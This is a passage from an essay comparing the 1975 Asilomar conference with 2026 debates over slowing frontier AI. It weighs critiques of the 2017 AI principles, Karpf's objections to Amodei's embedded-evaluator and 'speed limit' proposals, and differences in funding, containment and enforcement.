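Blue and Hogan think the Future of Life Institute repeated Asilomar's faults when it used the name for its 2017 principles. They say the principles gave the public little chance to take part, strengthened industry's control over AI policy, and promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a major priority now.

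The charge about participation is the easiest to support. The 2017 conference was invitation-only, and people outside it could read the results but had no say in the agenda. Blue and Hogan list well-known critics of the industry who neither attended nor signed, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Safiya Noble. These critics study harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. The organizers of the 1975 conference also mostly invited people who agreed with them about what the subject was.

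However, the two meetings left out different subjects. The organizers of 1975 set aside distant possibilities, but Blue and Hogan complain that the AI conference dwelt on superintelligence and neglected harms that researchers had already documented. The institute copied the 1975 organizers' power to choose the subject. The participants in 2017 addressed ethics but avoided specifics. Blue and Hogan note, for example, that the principle on privacy covers data that people generate but not data that companies collect about them.

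They also contrast the original conference, led by publicly funded scientists, with its successor, led by wealthy people and institutions with money in AI. The contrast is basically right, though somewhat too neat given Stanford's patent application and the academics who took part in 2017. An industry that would like to avoid regulation benefits from principles that cost companies nothing and suggest that developers are behaving responsibly.

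The 2023 pause letter is harder to explain this way, because it went against the laboratories' immediate interests. Blue and Hogan themselves say that such a pause conflicts with the industry's pursuit of profit. If the institute were simply serving the companies, it would not have asked for a pause.

Critics could reply that the letter still helped the industry indirectly. It described AI as enormously powerful, which is good advertising, and spoke of giving society "a chance to adapt", as if the public should adjust to whatever the laboratories built. Some signers may also have hoped to catch up with OpenAI during the pause. These are fair criticisms of the wording and perhaps of some signers, but the letter did still ask for a pause. The claim that the Asilomar procedure served industry is therefore weak for the letter, though fairly strong for the principles.

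### Companies that set their own pace

Karpf made a related objection in September 2026, five days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. He thought that Amodei was sincere but that his proposals all happened to benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way.

Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by a company has no such power. Pay is also a problem. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company, and if the industry pays them as much as its own staff, they are hardly independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's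 books before the energy company collapsed.

The same objection applies to parts of the 1970s system, in which biologists reviewed other biologists' experiments and many of the reviewers hoped to do similar ones. But the NIH backed the reviewers and could withdraw a grant, and Karpf is asking for something with that kind of power over AI companies.

Amodei's November essay goes some way toward meeting this objection. Amodei outlines legislation with five elements:

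1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to accept testing and audits.
3. They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would keep AI from improving itself without restraint.
5. Companies and the government would pace the development of frontier AI more generally.

The third item changes a voluntary arrangement into a legal duty, so that outside overseers have legal authority, as bank supervisors do, and don't depend on an invitation. The slowdown calls of 2026 therefore ask for more outside control than the Berg letter did, and it is wrong to describe them as a request for self-regulation.

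The fourth and newest item would require a company that finishes a frontier model to wait before using it to help build the next one. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), says that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

Suppose each new model needs the full help of the one before it, so work on it can't start until the wait is over. Even if AI became so fast that building a model took almost no time, a wait of *w* days would allow at most about 365/*w* generations a year. That is 26 with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. Anthropic's 14-day rule would therefore prevent an explosion within a single week but still allow extremely rapid change. It would also have little effect now. If a generation takes 120 days, adding 14 makes it about 12 percent longer, while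 adding 60 makes it 50 percent longer.

Karpf's question about who sets the pace remains. He had already said that Amodei favors the kind of regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage over its competitors, and a company that already follows a rule has little to change when the rule becomes law. AI developers are drafting the terms on which others will govern their technology, much as the RAC's scientists did in 1975. But politicians may not accept these terms. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

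### The conditions of 1975 and of 2026

Even people who admire everything about Asilomar should ask whether the same procedure would work for AI. The conditions have changed a great deal:

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of field | A few hundred specialists, many of whom knew one another | A huge worldwide field, but only a few companies at the front |
| Funding | Mostly public grants | Mostly investors and customers |
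| Competition | For discoveries and credit | For customers, capital and national advantage |
| Cost of pausing | Delayed papers and some lost time | Delayed products and possibly a lost lead |
| Ability to contain the hazard | Secure laboratories and weakened bacteria | Security, monitoring and restrictions on use, all imperfect |
| Enforcement | Loss of NIH grants after 1976 | Mostly voluntary commitments and informal federal pressure, with stronger bills proposed |

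A slowdown in frontier AI would at first need the agreement of perhaps half a dozen companies, whereas Berg had to persuade hundreds of independent laboratories. But agreement would be difficult because each company has much more to lose. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described a growing belief among AI developers that progress might soon have to slow but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

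Anthropic has since slowed down on its own, at least slightly. According to The Straits Times, it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This partly answers Amodei's question about what anyone would have done with extra time in 2023. The report attributes the shorter waiting period to the need to balance safety against investors' demand for new models. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and the biologists at Asilomar had no shareholders to consider. Its shares rose about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

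Those 18,000 issues also illustrate the problem of containment. A P3 laboratory had a door, an air filter and a host organism that survived poorly outside the lab, so one safeguard could fail without causing an accident. An AI company has layers of protection too, but a stolen model would work as well on someone else's computers as on the company's. AI developers have no equivalent of the weakened bacteria, so they can't easily offer the central bargain of 1975, which was more freedom in return for better containment.

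Funding may be the most important difference. Blue and Hogan quote Berg's 2008 warning that once corporate scientists begin to dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". By that standard, it was already too late for AI when the participants met in 2017, because companies employed many of the leading researchers and owned the most powerful computers.

Even if Berg's warning is right, a government can regulate a commercial industry, as it does with aviation, the precedent Amodei chose in June. But government agencies don't fund most frontier AI, so Congress would probably have to create the kind of power that the NIH had through its funding.

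*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals from members of Congress, each of which would set up a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. The strictest, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.
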